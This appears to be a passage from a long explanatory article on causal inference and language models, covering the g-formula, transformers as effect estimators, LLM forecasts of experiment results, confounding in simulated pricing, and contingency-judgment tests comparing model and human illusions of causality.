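The formula follows the order of events. The marker appears after the first dose, so its probabilities have to be those that the first dose produces. The second dose comes too late to affect the marker, so a2 does not appear in P(l | a1). The adjustment formula for one action weights by the plain P(z) instead. For the four possible plans:

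- both doses: 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78
- first dose only: 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.68
- second dose only: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.66
- neither: 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56

The first dose on its own adds 0.12 to the chance of recovery, and the second adds 0.10 whether or not the patient had the first. Together, the two doses add 0.22.

The usual way to adjust for the marker is to compare patients with the same marker. Among patients with a good marker, those who had both doses recover at a rate of 0.9 and those who had neither at 0.8. Among patients with a bad marker, the rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The difference is 0.10 in both groups, which leaves out the 0.12 from the first dose because that dose works entirely by improving the marker. An analyst who saw only these rates would conclude that the first dose does not help recovery.

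Ignoring the marker gives a worse estimate. Suppose a coin flip decides who gets the first dose, and doctors then give the second dose to 80% of patients with a bad marker and 20% of those with a good one. Among patients who had both doses, 65% recover, compared with 69% of those who had neither, so the drug appears slightly harmful. An analyst could therefore estimate the effect as −0.04, +0.10 or +0.22 from the same records, depending on how they treat the marker.

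The formula can also evaluate a treatment rule. If everybody gets the first dose and only patients with a bad marker get the second, the recovery rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71. That is 0.07 lower than with two doses for everybody, but 70% of patients avoid the second dose.

For longer plans, the calculation averages over what might happen next, given everything so far, and repeats this at every decision. *Learning Causality for Longitudinal Data* (2025) credits the general result, known as the g-formula, to a 1986 paper by Robins. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (Chen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) lists the three assumptions it needs: consistency, sequential ignorability and positivity. For the drug, consistency means that patients who happened to get the planned doses had the outcomes they would have had under the plan. Sequential ignorability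 means that, once we know a patient's recorded history, the doctor's decision carries no further information about how the patient would fare under the plan. Positivity means that patients with every kind of history have some chance of getting the dose the plan calls for. Positivity becomes hard to meet as plans grow longer. Ten yes-or-no decisions make 1,024 possible sequences, and most datasets will contain few or no patients for many of them.

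### Sequence models as estimators

The terms in the formula are all predictions of what comes next given what came before, which is what a language model learns to produce for text. Im and colleagues used this to turn such models into estimators of effects. In *Deep Autoregressive Models as Causal Inference Engines* (2024) they call their method "sequencification". It has three steps:

1. Write each record as a sequence, with causes before their effects and a special symbol to announce each variable. Where the causal graph allows several orders, pick one at random for each record.
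2. Train a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, to predict each item from those before it.
3. To estimate the effect of an action, let the model generate the variables that come before it, write in the chosen action, and read off the predicted outcome. Repeat this many times and average.

The order of operations in the last step determines whether the result is a forecast or a causal estimate. If a model trained on the hospital's records is told only that a patient got the treatment, it should predict recovery with probability 0.58. If the model first generates a severity from the whole population and the user then writes in "treated", the predicted probability of recovery averages 0.70. For the two-dose drug, the user likewise writes in the first dose, the model generates the marker, the user writes in the second dose, and the model predicts the chance of recovery.

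In one experiment, the task was to predict how far from the exit of a small maze a six-move path would end, averaged over starting positions. The transformer's average error over all 4,096 paths was slightly lower than that of a reinforcement learning model, even though that model was given its position after every move. When only the first four moves were specified, the transformer was still accurate, but the reinforcement learning model was wrong on nearly every path. The reinforcement learning model had learned to continue with the best moves, while the task was to predict the result of continuing with the usual ones. In a chess experiment, the transformer's estimates were off because White played differently in the test from how it had played in the training games.

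Another experiment used the abstracts of real computer science papers to test whether including a theorem raises the chance of acceptance. Im and colleagues simulated the acceptances, so they knew the true effect and could vary the strength of the confounding, which came from fashionable words in the title.

| Confounding | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.028 |
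| Plain comparison | 0.065 | 0.097 | 0.160 |
| GPT-2, pre-trained on text | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2, no pre-training | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |

With strong confounding, the plain comparison gave an effect almost six times too large, while the estimate from the pre-trained GPT-2 was within about 10% of the truth. The plain comparison was more accurate than the pre-trained GPT-2 when confounding was weak. The untrained version estimated practically no effect because it could not interpret the abstracts.

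All of this assumes that somebody already knows the full causal graph and has recorded every variable in it. The transformer learns the probabilities, while the graph determines the order of the sequence and the formula to apply. If a user puts the complication from the earlier hospital example before the treatment that caused it, the model will hold the complication fixed and return the wrong effect without warning. Bynum and Cho (2024), in *Language Models as Causal Effect Generators*, use the same split between graph and model to generate data. A user draws any graph, and a language model fills in each variable given only the text of its parents. The data describe no real population, but their true effects are known, so researchers can use the data to test estimation methods.

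Other networks estimate the g-formula directly from patient histories. *DeepBlip* (2025) describes one of them, G-Net, which learns how a patient's measurements develop, simulates possible futures under the planned treatments and averages the outcomes. Such networks usually have to be retrained for every dataset. Chen and colleagues avoid this by training a single transformer, PICLE-PFN, on artificial datasets from randomly generated causal models, where a simulation can supply the true result of any plan. Given a new dataset and what the plan would have prescribed at each point in the recorded histories, PICLE-PFN returns an estimate without further training. It had the lowest error in six of seven test settings, by up to 12.2% against the strongest rival, and ran at least 100 times faster than a method of similar accuracy. The user does not have to draw a graph because the method uses the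 order of events instead. But the three assumptions still have to hold, so an unrecorded confounder would bias this estimate too.

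## Predicting an effect from general knowledge

People often have to choose an action before they have any data on its effects. A clinic that has never sent text reminders may want to know how many more patients would turn up if it did. A language model can answer only from what it learned from text, and researchers disagree about how accurate such answers can be.

### The causal parrots argument

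*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known sceptical argument. Its first premise is that observations of a system do not determine the effects of acting on it unless we add causal assumptions, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem. The hospital's table was an example, since two graphs fitted the same counts but led to opposite advice. The second premise is that language models learn only from text and contain no explicit causal assumptions, such as structural equations. It seems to follow that no amount of text or computing power would enable them to predict what an action will do.

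Yet models often answer causal questions correctly. Zečević and colleagues attribute this to text containing causal statements as well as observations. Their example is the correlation between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates, which national wealth may explain. In a simplified version, half of all countries are rich. Each rich country has a 50% chance of eating a lot of chocolate and, independently, a 50% chance of winning many prizes. Poor countries do neither. A quarter of all countries then win many prizes, compared with half of those that eat a lot of chocolate, because all of the latter are rich.

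Somebody who has read that wealth drives both chocolate consumption and research, and that chocolate does nothing for research, knows that giving every country chocolate would leave the proportion at a quarter. The text they read contains the causal assumption that the theorem requires. With only these figures, they might think that chocolate doubles a country's chances.

Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models get causal questions right only when the relevant fact was in the training text and repeating it was the best way to reduce training error. If so, a model has no means of answering questions the text doesn't cover, and it will repeat the text's mistakes.

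A proof would have to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text, show that repeating them minimises training error, and show that models give those facts as answers. Zečević and colleagues consider the first two steps nearly infeasible and tested only the third, with mixed results. GPT-3 answered 9 of 20 questions about causal chains correctly. GPT-4 answered all 20 correctly, but they suggest this may be because an earlier version of the test was already public.

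Two of their results fit the conjecture poorly. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 correctly answered every question about chains of invented things such as "Quab" and "Blaong". No text states any causal facts about these things, so GPT-4 had to use the links in the prompt, as in the tests with random variable names. The other result concerns a textbook graph in which a burglary or an earthquake sets off an alarm, and two neighbours, John and Mary, may then phone. GPT-4 replied that it had no information about these people and could not say what they would do. That was a reasonable answer to the question as asked, but a model that only repeats its training text might have given the textbook's answer instead.

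### What memory explains

Kıcıman and colleagues (2023) reported high accuracy for GPT models on the Tübingen pairs. The model gets only the names of the two variables and has to pick which one affects the other.

Zečević and colleagues reply that they would expect this from a model that only repeats what it has read. The models did not use the measurements that the collection includes for each of its 108 pairs, and encyclopaedias state many of the answers. Some pairs are also poor tests. One consists of the week of a measurement and the protein content of cows' milk in that week. The collection's compilers do not guarantee that all its answers are correct.

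A model might also have memorised the test. Kıcıman and colleagues checked for this by having GPT-3.5 complete parts of the dataset. According to the survey *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 reproduced 58% of the missing cells and 19% of the rows without error. The dataset was therefore probably in the model's training text, but the model's recall was well below its accuracy on the causal questions.

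The model may still have known the facts from elsewhere, which is not a problem if the user just wants a correct prediction. As Zečević and colleagues acknowledge, most people know that it is colder on mountains without having analysed any measurements. But if models only recite, they should do better on causal relations that occur in their training text than on others. *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025) found no such advantage for relations in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. This is weak evidence against recitation, because a model may need to see a statement more than 100 times to memorise it reliably.

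The Tübingen pairs also test only which of two variables causes the other, and in most cases somebody has written the answer down. The harder question is whether a model can combine what it has read to predict the result of an action nobody has reported.

### Predicting the results of experiments

New randomised experiments are a good test of how well language models predict effects from general knowledge. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024), Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 effects and 105,165 participants. For each experimental condition, they prompted GPT-4 to simulate how a range of Americans would respond. The predicted effect was the difference between the simulated responses in two conditions.

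The correlation between GPT-4's predicted effects and the actual effects was 0.85, at least as high as that of human forecasters. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

The later version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. It reports that GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations were again high for studies that had not been published or posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and for models with downloadable weights. Correlations were lower in a second archive of 15 megastudies with 606 effects, though still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. A megastudy tests many treatments against the same outcome, so it resembles a clinic's choice among several reminder messages.

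The results for unpublished studies are hard to reconcile with the literal form of the conjecture, because those results were not in the training text. The text surely contained reports of many similar experiments, as a defender of the conjecture could reply, but predicting a new result from similar ones is more than recitation, and human experts do it too. It is unclear how well this works for actions unlike any that people have written about.

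In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) tested GPT-3.5 on the surge in British prices, which began after the model's training data ended in September 2021. The prompts described a person and recent price rises, such as 17% for food and 88% for energy, and asked how that person would see inflation. GPT-3.5's answers tracked the Bank of England's household survey on average at short horizons, but they matched individual respondents only weakly. Anesti and colleagues concluded that the model lacked a consistent understanding of how consumer price inflation works.

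Results also vary between collections of experiments. Kong, Jin and Zhang (2026), in *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation*, cite a project that replicated about 75% of 156 psychology and management experiments with simulated participants. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, report that simulations of 11 behavioural economics experiments predicted individual answers well but reproduced only about half of the treatment effects.

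### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects in the 70 survey experiments. Correlation does not reveal this error. If three messages raise attendance by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is 1, but every prediction is double the true effect. These predictions would identify the best message, but they would mislead a clinic deciding whether any message was worth its cost.

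People also overestimate effects. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) found that the average forecast for 100 research projects was too high, though it still predicted the actual effect quite well. More confident forecasters were less accurate. However, Gui and Toubia point out that GPT-4's unadjusted predictions in the survey experiments had larger errors than the human forecasts.

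The size of the error also depends on the model. In *LLMs in the Lab*, every model got the direction of the effects right, but Gemini consistently made them too large. Training on past experiments improves predictions. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for unseen studies came 36% closer to the distribution of human answers (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*). A user without such data can compare a model's earlier predictions with known results and scale down new ones accordingly.

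### When a prompt works as an observation

Suppose a shop wants to know how a higher price would affect sales of a jar of coffee. It asks a model to play a customer, first with a price of $4 in the prompt and then, in a separate conversation, with a price of $8. The prompt leaves out most of the situation, and the model may fill in the missing details differently for each price. The comparison may therefore not isolate the effect of price, even though only one number in the prompt has changed.

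In this hypothetical market, rival brands are cheap in half of all weeks and expensive in the other half. The coffee usually follows the market: it costs $8 in 80% of the expensive weeks and in 20% of the cheap ones. The chance that a customer buys it depends on both prices:

| | Rivals cheap | Rivals expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee at $4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coffee at $8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The higher price reduces the chance of a purchase by 0.2 in either kind of week. If the shop itself sets the price, rivals' prices stay as they are, and the adjustment formula gives:

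- do(price = $4): 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.60
- do(price = $8): 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.40

A customer who merely sees the coffee at $8 can infer that it is probably an expensive week. A model that makes the same inference will answer with the conditional probabilities:

- price seen to be $4: 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48
- price seen to be $8: 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.52

The model would then predict that doubling the price slightly increases sales, a reversal like the hospital's.

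Gui and Toubia found this pattern with 40 grocery products and GPT-4o-mini. They varied each price from zero to twice the normal level, in 11 steps, and first had the model fill in facts that the price should not affect. When the prompt gave a higher price, the model also gave higher values for the price the customer had supposedly paid last time, the price of a competing product and the number of days until the product expired. In a real experiment, a randomly chosen price cannot alter a customer's last purchase, because that purchase has already happened. But the model invents a simulated customer's last purchase after it is given the price, so the price can influence it.

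Gui and Toubia then compared simulated purchases with the answers of about 1,000 Americans. Demand fell as the price rose among the human respondents, but in the simulation it first rose and then fell, even when the price of zero was left out. The results may differ partly because each person answered questions about all 40 products at random prices, while the model answered each question in a separate conversation. The human respondents may therefore have noticed that the prices were artificial.

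When Gui and Toubia added customers' demographic characteristics to the prompt, using 500 invented people for each product, the demand curve improved but was still wrong. A price might suggest many other facts, with no clear point at which to stop adding them, and each addition can itself change the simulated behavior. For example, mentioning rivals' prices draws attention to them, although many real shoppers would never have thought about them. In ordinary data analysis, by contrast, adjusting for a recorded variable does not change how people behaved.

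Gui and Toubia instead recommend telling the model about the design of the experiment, which researchers normally hide from human participants. If the prompt explains that the price was chosen at random, the price is no longer evidence about anything else. In the graph, this removes the arrows into the price. The explanation improved the results of every model they tested, with and without reasoning. Kong and colleagues found that such an explanation was enough to bring the answers of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 4.0 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 into line with human answers on the same pricing task.

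In two games where players had to draw conclusions from other people's behaviour, the models needed guidance on how to reason about the other players as well as a description of the study's design. Revealing the design also has a drawback, because researchers hide it from human participants partly to stop them from giving the answers they think the researchers want. A simulated customer who knows that the study is about prices may pay more attention to prices than a real customer in a supermarket would.

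Hewitt and colleagues also used separate prompts that did not reveal the design, so some of the prediction errors in their study could have the same cause. The problem is probably less serious when the treatment is a message to read, because a model can infer less about the rest of the situation from a message than from a price.

### Correcting the prediction with data

A prediction made without data can still be useful once data arrive, if we know roughly how wrong such predictions tend to be. Suppose a model predicts that text reminders will raise attendance at a clinic by 6 percentage points. Its past predictions were about twice the actual effects, so the clinic halves this one to 3. When its past predictions are halved too, their errors have a standard deviation of about 2 points.

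The clinic then runs a trial. The standard way to combine the two figures is to weight each by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

combined estimate = (m/s² + d/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

Here m is the corrected prediction, s its standard deviation, d the result of the trial and e its standard error. If about half the patients attend anyway, a trial with 600 patients has a standard error of about 4 points. If the result is an increase of 7 points, the combined estimate is 3.8 points. With 10,000 patients, the standard error is about 1 point, and the same result gives a combined estimate of 6.2 points.

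If the clinic had not halved the prediction, the estimates would have been 6.2 and 6.8. The starting value therefore matters much more in a small trial than in a large one. Starting values that are too large can be harmful. *Hypothesizing effect size* argues that allowing for implausibly large average effects has contributed to science's problems with replication.

A model's predictions can also reduce the noise in a trial without biasing the result. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) have a model assess the participants, then use its assessments and the other recorded characteristics to forecast each participant's outcome. They compare how far the treated and untreated participants depart from their forecasts. Good forecasts remove differences between participants that have nothing to do with the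 treatment. Because treatment is assigned at random, any errors in the forecasts affect both groups equally on average.

When Lowe and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini whether each defendant in a study of reoffending would be arrested again, it predicted that none would. Asking which of two defendants was more likely to reoffend worked better, and they used the answers to calculate a score for each person. In a trial of whether free access to scientific papers leads to more citations, this method improved precision in one setting by as much as increasing the sample size by nearly 50% would have. The method requires that the forecast for a participant not depend on whether that participant got the treatment. A model that had memorized the papers' actual citation counts could violate this condition.

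In *Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?*, Ruan, Ma and colleagues (2025) add a weight that depends on how closely the predictions track the real outcomes for each kind of participant. Uninformative predictions get a weight of zero, so they do no harm in a large enough trial.

In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) distinguish this kind of statistical correction from attempts to make simulated participants more lifelike through better prompts or training. They consider such attempts suitable for exploring ideas, but think a study meant to confirm an effect needs data from people.

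## Judging from a record of trials whether an action works at all

Someone who often has headaches takes a herbal remedy on some days and not on others, and most of the headaches go away. Before asking how much the remedy helps, they need to know whether it helps at all. Psychologists have studied this kind of judgment for decades with a standard test, and researchers have given the same test to language models since 2024.

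### The contingency judgment task

In a typical version, participants imagine that they are doctors and look at the records of invented patients, one at a time. Each record shows whether the patient took a certain drug and whether the patient recovered. Participants usually see 20 to 100 patients, according to *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015). At the end, they rate the drug from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective).

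There are four kinds of trial, and the letters stand for the number of each:

| | Recovered | Did not recover |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | a | b |
| Did not take it | c | d |

The contingency, written ΔP, is how much more often patients recover with the drug than without it:

ΔP = a/(a+b) − c/(c+d)

If 80 of 100 patients who take the drug recover, and so do 80 of 100 who don't take it, ΔP is 0. The drug has apparently done nothing, even though 80 people took it and got better. A negative ΔP suggests that the drug prevents recovery.

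ΔP is the plain comparison from the hospital example, so it measures the effect of an action only if there is no confounding. The experiments meet this condition because the program that produces the records lets nothing influence both the treatment and the recovery. (The measure of causal strength in the noisy-OR model, which belongs to the next section, is also zero when ΔP is zero.)

### The illusion of causality in people

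People are fairly good at detecting real effects. According to *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, they reliably distinguish causes that produce an outcome from causes that prevent it in their ratings, which also reflect how strong the relationship is. But when ΔP is zero, they tend to give positive ratings, which is called the illusion of causality.

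Ng, Lee and Lovibond (2023), in *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, used a story about a machine that has a light and sometimes gives a man an electric shock. They avoided a medical story because people may expect a drug to work. Participants saw 32 trials, 24 of them with the light on. A shock followed in three quarters of the trials with the light on and three quarters of those with it off. Participants rated the light as a cause of the shocks on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average rating was 56.8. In a second experiment, the light was on in half the trials and shocks came in half the trials, and the average rating was 43.0.

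The illusion is stronger when the outcome is frequent. Matute and colleagues describe many experiments in which the outcome occurs more often for one group than for another, for example in 75% of trials versus 25%, while ΔP is zero for both. The first group consistently gives higher ratings. *On the interchangeability of presentation order for cause and effect* describes one of the earliest studies, in which participants chose on each of 40 trials whether to press a button and watched whether a light came on. They judged the button more effective when the light came on more often, even if pressing made no difference. *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade* reports the same pattern with a light bulb. How often the bulb lit up accounted for about 14% of the variation in people's sense of control in one experiment and 49% in another.

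The illusion that a useless action works is also stronger when the action is frequent, and it is strongest when the action and the outcome are both frequent. One reason may be that the two then occur together more often, and people seem to give these cases more weight than cases with only the action, only the outcome, or neither. If 75% of 100 patients take a useless drug and 75% recover, about 56 patients take it and recover. If both figures are 25%, only about 6 do.

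Researchers disagree about whether the error arises while people take in the records or when they form a judgment from them. Ng and colleagues found evidence for both. They asked participants how many shocks to expect in 100 observations with the light on, and in 100 with it off. In the first experiment, the correct answer to both questions was 75, but the average answers were 71.5 with the light on and 44.8 with it off. People had therefore learned the wrong rate for the trials without the light, perhaps because they saw only eight of them. In the second experiment, with 16 trials of each kind, the averages were 53.3 and 47.0, close to the correct 50. The ratings were still well above zero. Many people therefore knew both rates roughly but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

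The Rescorla–Wagner model, a simple learning rule, produces a temporary version of the illusion. Each cue that is present gains or loses strength in proportion to the prediction error. The drug is one cue, and the general setting, which is always present, is another. With the learning rates from a simulation by Matute and colleagues, a first patient who takes the drug and recovers adds 0.24 to the drug's strength and 0.08 to the setting's. After a second such patient, the strengths are 0.40 and 0.13. The setting gains strength on its own only when patients recover without the drug, and the drug then gradually loses its strength. This takes longest when both the drug and recovery are frequent.

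### Is it reasonable to pay more attention to coincidences?

Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, cites earlier work showing that when two events are both rare, their joint occurrence is better evidence of a link than their joint absence.

Suppose that 10% of people take a certain drug and 10% develop a rash. If the two are unrelated, 1% of people have both and 81% have neither. If instead half of those who take the drug get the rash, and the overall frequencies are the same, 5% have both and 85% have neither. Finding a person with both is five times as likely in the second case, while finding a person with neither is only 1.05 times as likely and so is almost no evidence of a link.

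When both events are common, a case where neither occurs is stronger evidence of a link than a case where both occur. Suppose 75% of all patients take a drug and 75% of all patients recover. If the drug is linked to recovery, so that 85% of those who take it recover, a patient who took the drug and recovered is 1.13 times as likely as if there were no link, and a patient who did neither is 2.2 times as likely. Giving the most weight to cases where both events occur works well when the events are rare, but it misleads people when both are common, which is also when the illusion of a causal link is strongest.

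People can also explain away evidence against a cause they believe in. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) describes how they may assume that something else produced the outcome when the cause was absent. A believer in the drug can then accept that untreated patients recovered just as often and still credit the drug with the treated patients' recoveries. The same review links the illusion to events that are unusually common or rare, but Ng and colleagues found it when every frequency was 50%.

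### When people choose whom to treat

In the active version of the task, participants decide for each patient whether to give the drug. Most want their patients to recover, so they give it often, which strengthens the illusion.

*Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control* reports that gamblers gave a drug that did nothing an average rating of 70.6, compared with 57.2 in a comparison group. Participants who gave the drug more often also rated it higher, with a correlation of 0.42. This could be because people use a drug more when they believe in it. Matute and colleagues describe two experiments that help to settle this. In the first, each observer watched the sequence of treatments and recoveries that an active participant had produced, and the two groups gave similar ratings. In the second, some participants had a small supply of the drug and others a large one.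 How often the drug was given affected the ratings more than whether participants gave it themselves or only watched.

Side effects can weaken the illusion for the same reason. In another experiment that Matute and colleagues describe, participants gave a useless drug less often if it always caused side effects, and were less likely to think it worked. The lack of side effects may be part of the appeal of homeopathy, which people can take as often as they like.

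Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2025), in *Reducing the causal illusion*, tested ways to reduce people's tendency to believe that an ineffective treatment works. In each of three experiments, about 200 people decided whether to give a drug to each of 30 patients, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Some participants read that they had plenty of money for the drug, and others that money was tight. Those with plenty treated more patients, and in the first two experiments they also rated the drug as more effective. A bonus of up to £2 for an accurate rating, twice the basic payment, made no clear difference. Telling people about the illusion and advising them to compare treated with untreated patients lowered the ratings, apparently because participants then treated fewer patients.

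Treating too many patients makes the estimate of ΔP less precise. With a 70% recovery rate, treating 15 of the 30 patients gives a standard error of about 17 percentage points. Treating 27 raises it to about 28 points, because only three patients are left untreated. Treating all 30 makes ΔP impossible to calculate. These chance errors go in both directions, so they would not produce a positive average by themselves, but people who happen to see a negative difference cannot report it on a scale that stops at 0.

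### Three language models and 1,000 medical records

In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) adapted the task for language models. They wrote 100 pairs of treatments and illnesses of four kinds: invented names such as "Glimber", placeholders such as "treatment A", alternative medicine such as acupuncture, and established drugs such as paracetamol. For each pair, a program generated ten lists of 20 to 100 patients, always with a ΔP of zero. The prompt asked the model to act as a doctor or medical researcher and rate the treatment's effectiveness from 0 to 100, with 50 labelled "quite effective". The model had to reply with only a number.

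The table sets the average ratings beside those of people in the experiments above. The designs differ, so it is only a rough comparison.

| | Average rating at ΔP = 0 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 |
| People, light and shocks both frequent (Ng and colleagues) | 56.8 |
| People, light and shocks half the time (Ng and colleagues) | 43.0 |
| People choosing whom to treat, comparison group (*Pathological gamblers*) | 57.2 |

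GPT-4o-mini never gave the correct rating of 0. Claude gave it 4.6% of the time and Gemini 20.5%. Carro and colleagues published identical summary figures for two settings of the models' randomness, which may be a copying mistake. But the averages at the default setting (75.2, 43.5 and 33.8) were close to the published ones.

They conclude that the models have not reliably learned to use contingency, and that the results support the view that language models reproduce causal language without understanding it. The first conclusion is fair for these three models under these instructions. The ratings are not enough to support the second, because people also give ratings well above zero, and nobody concludes from this that people have no understanding of causes.

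An earlier version of the study under the same title, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), included two other tasks. In one, the models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations. When they wrote as journalists, 35.4% of GPT-4o-mini's headlines made a causal claim, compared with 28.9% of Gemini's and 17.5% of Claude's. An earlier study found exaggeration in 22% of press releases written by people. GPT-4o-mini was no more careful when an abstract included the warning that correlation does not imply causation.

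The other task was about superstitions, such as the belief that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. The models read two testimonies that gave no good reason to believe in the link, then rated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. GPT-4o-mini's average was 57.0, Claude's 27.3 and Gemini's 13.7. The researchers treat any answer above 0 as an illusion, but they asked the models for the probability of the outcome, not the effect of the cause. Most people have some bad luck over seven years whether or not they break a mirror, so an answer above 0 can be correct even if the mirror has no effect.

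### Is zero the only correct answer?

In the contingency task, zero is the best single estimate, but the records don't prove that the drug has no effect. Suppose that in a list of 100 patients, the longest in the study, 20 of the 50 treated patients recover and so do 20 of the 50 untreated patients. The difference in recovery rates is 0, with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/50 + 0.4 × 0.6/50) = 0.098, so the 95% interval runs from about −19 to +19 percentage points.

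The shorter lists contain even less evidence. In the one Carro and colleagues print, 13 of the 26 patients who took the drug recovered, as did 3 of the 6 who did not take it. (Their summary of this example gives recovery rates of 80%, but the list gives 50%. The contingency is zero in either case.) The interval for this list is about ±44 points. The list might also encourage an illusion, because most patients took the drug and the first 13 all took it and recovered.

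A doctor with past experience of similar drugs could reasonably expect some benefit. Suppose such drugs raise recovery by 30 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The formula for combining a prediction with data, from the section on general knowledge, then gives estimates of 9 points for the 100 patients and 21 for the printed list. A rating somewhat above zero can therefore be sensible, but ratings of 33 to 76 are harder to justify this way. However, the scale is not in percentage points, and a model might call a small benefit "quite effective".

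Carro and colleagues found that the models gave slightly higher ratings to treatments with invented or placeholder names, such as "treatment A" for "illness B", than to real ones, such as paracetamol for fever. This is also evidence against the defence that the models relied on medical knowledge, which should have produced the opposite pattern. A general expectation that drugs work could still have influenced the ratings.

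### A habit of rating

Some of the human illusion comes from the rating scale. Ng and colleagues gave half their participants a scale from −100 (definitely prevents shock) to 100 (definitely causes shock), with "no effect" in the middle. When the light and shocks were frequent, these participants gave an average rating of 39.3, compared with 56.8 for the other half. When the light and shocks each occurred half the time, the averages were 17.0 and 43.0. Both groups had seen the same kind of trials and reported similar frequencies of shocks.

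People tend to avoid the ends of a scale, and the correct answer, zero, is at the end of the usual scale. That scale also gives people no way to answer that the cause prevents the outcome. Random answers would average 50 on the usual scale and 0 on the wider one, which extends below zero. The illusion remained on the wider scale, so it is real, but the usual scale makes it look much larger than it is. Vinas and colleagues raise the opposite possibility, that people favor a zero in the middle of the scale, which would make the illusion look too small.

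Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme values too. Claude and Gemini both had a median rating of 50, which has at least three possible explanations. The models may have chosen the middle of the scale because they were uncertain. They may have used 50 for its labelled meaning, "quite effective". Or they may have ignored the untreated patients and reported the share of treated patients who recovered, which is exactly 50% in the printed list.

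### Tests that would separate the explanations

The study had no matched group of people and no lists in which the treatment really helped or harmed. Without such lists, we can't tell whether a model that rates a useless drug 40 would rate an effective one 90 or also 40. The table shows what each explanation predicts if the researchers change one feature of a typical list at a time.

| Change | Untreated patients ignored | Reasonable prior | Habit of rating |
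|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many patients, same percentages | No change | Rating falls towards 0 | No change |
| Recovery falls from 50% to 20% in both groups | Rating falls | Little change | Little change |
| Recovery rises among untreated patients only | No change | Rating falls | Little change |
| Scale runs from −100 to 100 | Rating stays well above 0 | Rating stays slightly above 0 | Rating moves near 0 |

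Varying the number of patients is probably the most useful way to test for a prior. If a doctor expects a benefit of 30 points, their estimate falls from 9 points with 100 patients to about 1 point with 1,000. A model whose ratings stay at 75 regardless of the number of patients is not behaving like that doctor.

Researchers should also check whether the models can count the four kinds of trial. A model that has to answer with a single number cannot write out its working, and it could easily miscount a list of 100 patients. Giving it the four totals would remove that difficulty, as would letting it run a short program, which agents of late 2026 routinely do with data. Asking the two questions about frequencies that Ng and colleagues used would then show whether any remaining error lies in the model's estimates of the rates or in the conclusion it draws from them.

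### Order of mention and order in time

Every line in the medical lists mentions the drug before the recovery. That order might itself suggest a causal link, as it often did for GPT-4o in the stories by Yamin and colleagues.

Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*, studied how the order of events stated in training data affects a model's answers about cause. They created 100 fictional events with names like "event12", linked some of them in a causal graph, and further trained LLaMA-2 models on sentences that stated only which event came before another. They then tested whether a model would answer that the first event caused the second, that the second caused the first, or that neither caused the other.

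When the training sentences always had the form "X preceded Y", the smallest model chose "X causes Y" in 92.6% of cases, but chose "Y is caused by X", which means the same thing, in 1.9%. After training on "Y followed X", it chose the first wording in 0% of cases and the second in 100%. The model had learned the order of the words rather than inferred a cause. Larger models made the same error, but it shrank when even a tenth of the training sentences used the other order.

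When the word order was randomised, the smallest model correctly ruled out that a later event caused an earlier one in 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. But all the models, especially the largest, concluded too often that the earlier event caused the later one. People also commit this error, known as the *post hoc* fallacy. The earlier event did cause the later one in the test pairs, so the models gave true answers, but they were wrong to infer them from timing alone.

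It helped to add sentences stating which events did and did not cause others. The model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y" for pairs without such a statement. These results come from 2023 models that learned about the events in training, so they don't show how a current model would read a list of patients in a prompt. An easy test would be to reverse the two entries on each line of the list.

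### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the contingency task with 2026 models. The older results may not apply to these models, since most of those tested in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) avoided a different error that people make about independent causes.

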